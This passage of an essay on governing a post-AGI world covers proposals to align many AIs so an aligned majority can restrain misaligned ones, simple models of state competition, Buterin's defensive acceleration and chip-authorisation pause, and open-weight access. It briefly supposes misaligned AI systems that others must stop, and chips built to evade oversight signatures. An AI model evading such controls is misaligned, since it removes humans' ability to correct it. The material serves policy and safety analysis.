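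To improve the odds, he proposes that developers align as many AIs as they can, so that the aligned majority has the motive and the strength to stop the misaligned few. The aligned AIs need not have identical values, as long as their values overlap on something tolerable for humans. He also wants brain-computer interfaces that would let people take part in AI society directly.

Others have looked for ways to make the strong care about the weak. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Richard Ngo proposed the relationship between parents and children as a model for a very unequal world, and that Jacob Steinhardt suggested building large collections of examples of kind AI behaviour, like moral fables, for future models to learn from. According to Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), when someone asked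 Ngo how to get such love and care started, he answered that there was lots of work to do. Parents love their children partly because selection favours those who look after their relatives, but selection would not give an AI the same motive.

### Whether competing states keep treating people well

Most people now depend on their governments for protection, and governments compete too. At the same July 2025 workshop, Morgan MacInnes presented an argument, developed with Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel, that how a society organises itself affects both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies. Selection therefore acts on institutions, but not for the people's benefit. In Schaeffer's summary, a seemingly harmless technology can reduce wellbeing when competition is fierce enough, by giving an advantage to institutions that limit wellbeing.

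Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Each step of the argument is hard to deny, so the interesting question is how strong the effect is. A simple model gives some idea. Suppose there are 100 states. Cheap surveillance cameras harm nobody directly, but they let a state govern without its citizens' consent, and states that do this become 10% stronger. When a repressive state and a free one clash, the repressive one wins 110 times out of 210, or about 52% of the time, and the loser adopts the winner's institutions. If one state turns repressive, its institutions have a 9% chance of eventually taking over all 100, compared with 1% without the cameras' advantage. Once every state is repressive, a single state that becomes free has about one chance in 138,000 of reversing the process.

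With two states, the same model gives a repressive newcomer a 52% chance and a free newcomer a 48% chance, so selection has almost no effect and the outcome is mostly luck.

Liam Patell replies, using evolutionary game theory, that two competing states can both keep treating their citizens well. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its behaviour alone. It might hold if each state watches the other closely. If one cuts pensions to buy drones, the other can do the same, leaving both poorer and neither with an edge. Among 50 states, however, one that cut pensions might overtake dozens of others before enough of them responded, and each would prefer to leave the response to others.

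The two results are compatible, since MacInnes's depends on intense competition and Patell's on a particular number of competitors. Patell's assumption looks reasonable for AI because the United States and China dominate it, but nine countries have nuclear weapons and many more could run capable open-weight models. His result is also a problem for people who want both speed and many independent powers. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two centuries, countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated, because leaders feared falling behind. Accelerationists can cite this in favour of having many competing powers, but the same fear drives the competition that, on MacInnes's account, makes governments treat their citizens worse.

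### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a different kind of acceleration, d/acc, in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The d stands mainly for defensive but also for decentralised and democratic. He agrees with e/acc that most technology has been good and that delay does harm. But he thinks AI is an exception because it could overtake us as the most capable kind of mind, and he argues that people should choose which technologies to speed up.

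Buterin wants technologies that give everyone the kind of protection mountains have long given small communities. Mountains helped people govern themselves in Switzerland and in the highlands of Southeast Asia, where they could live beyond the reach of lowland states. Better air filtering and faster vaccines would blunt engineered pandemics. Software mathematically proved free of certain bugs would be harder to attack, and tools that let large groups check claims would weaken propaganda. Enough of these technologies would create the strong defensive advantage that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future.

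If AI makes attack very easy, improving defences could make both sides worse off unless the improvement is large enough. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, since a modest arsenal is then enough to keep the peace. They do less well when attack has a strong advantage, because war is likely. They do worst in between, presumably because peace is still possible there but requires enormous arsenals.

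Defences also do nothing about undercutting. Even in a country with perfect firewalls and clean air, careful freight companies can lose business to foreign ones that have dropped their reviewers. Strong defences would at least let the country ban the foreign carriers without fearing an invasion, as long as its people accepted more expensive freight.

In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin argued for holding users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed an authorisation every week, and each signature would cover every chip or none. The signatories therefore could not exempt a favoured laboratory, a possibility that makes other plans for a pause look like a route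 to consolidation. There would still be an incentive to build chips that ignored the signatures.

### Access as a check on power

Others think the best defence is to let everyone have the strongest models. Jeremy Howard, who wants self-improving AI opened up to everyone, argued in a 2023 essay that restricting AI to a few organisations would concentrate power, a danger as great as any misuse. In the June 2026 thread reproduced by Willison, he added that if a leading lab keeps its best model for its own research while limiting what others can do with it, the frontier advances and the imbalance of power grows. His case for open access is a direct answer to Forethought's worry about coups by people with exclusive access.

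Wide access equalises the quality of AI much more than the quantity. If a company with 100,000 chips and a group with 16 run the same model, the company can run 6,250 times as many copies. Publishing the model prevents the company from secretly having a better one, but the company still has nearly all the AI labour.

The argument from selection, however, counts against wide access. Wide access increases both the number of variants and the number of people choosing among them, and no developer can recall a model that people have downloaded.

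Wide access also leaves less room for error. If 1,000 people can use a dangerous ability and each has one chance in a million of trying to cause a disaster with it, the chance that anyone tries is 0.1%. If a million people can use it, the chance is 63%. Defences then have to work against every attempt, so Howard's policy is much safer if the world has already carried out Buterin's. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that at the 2025 workshop, Stephen Casper of MIT treated the spread of highly capable open-weight models as a serious prospect and outlined practices that could reduce the danger if it happens.

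Putting defence first can mean keeping a model from most people for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic decided by itself who got protection. A fixed waiting period before wider release, with early access for anyone who maintains widely used software, would preserve most of the defenders' head start without leaving that choice to the developer.
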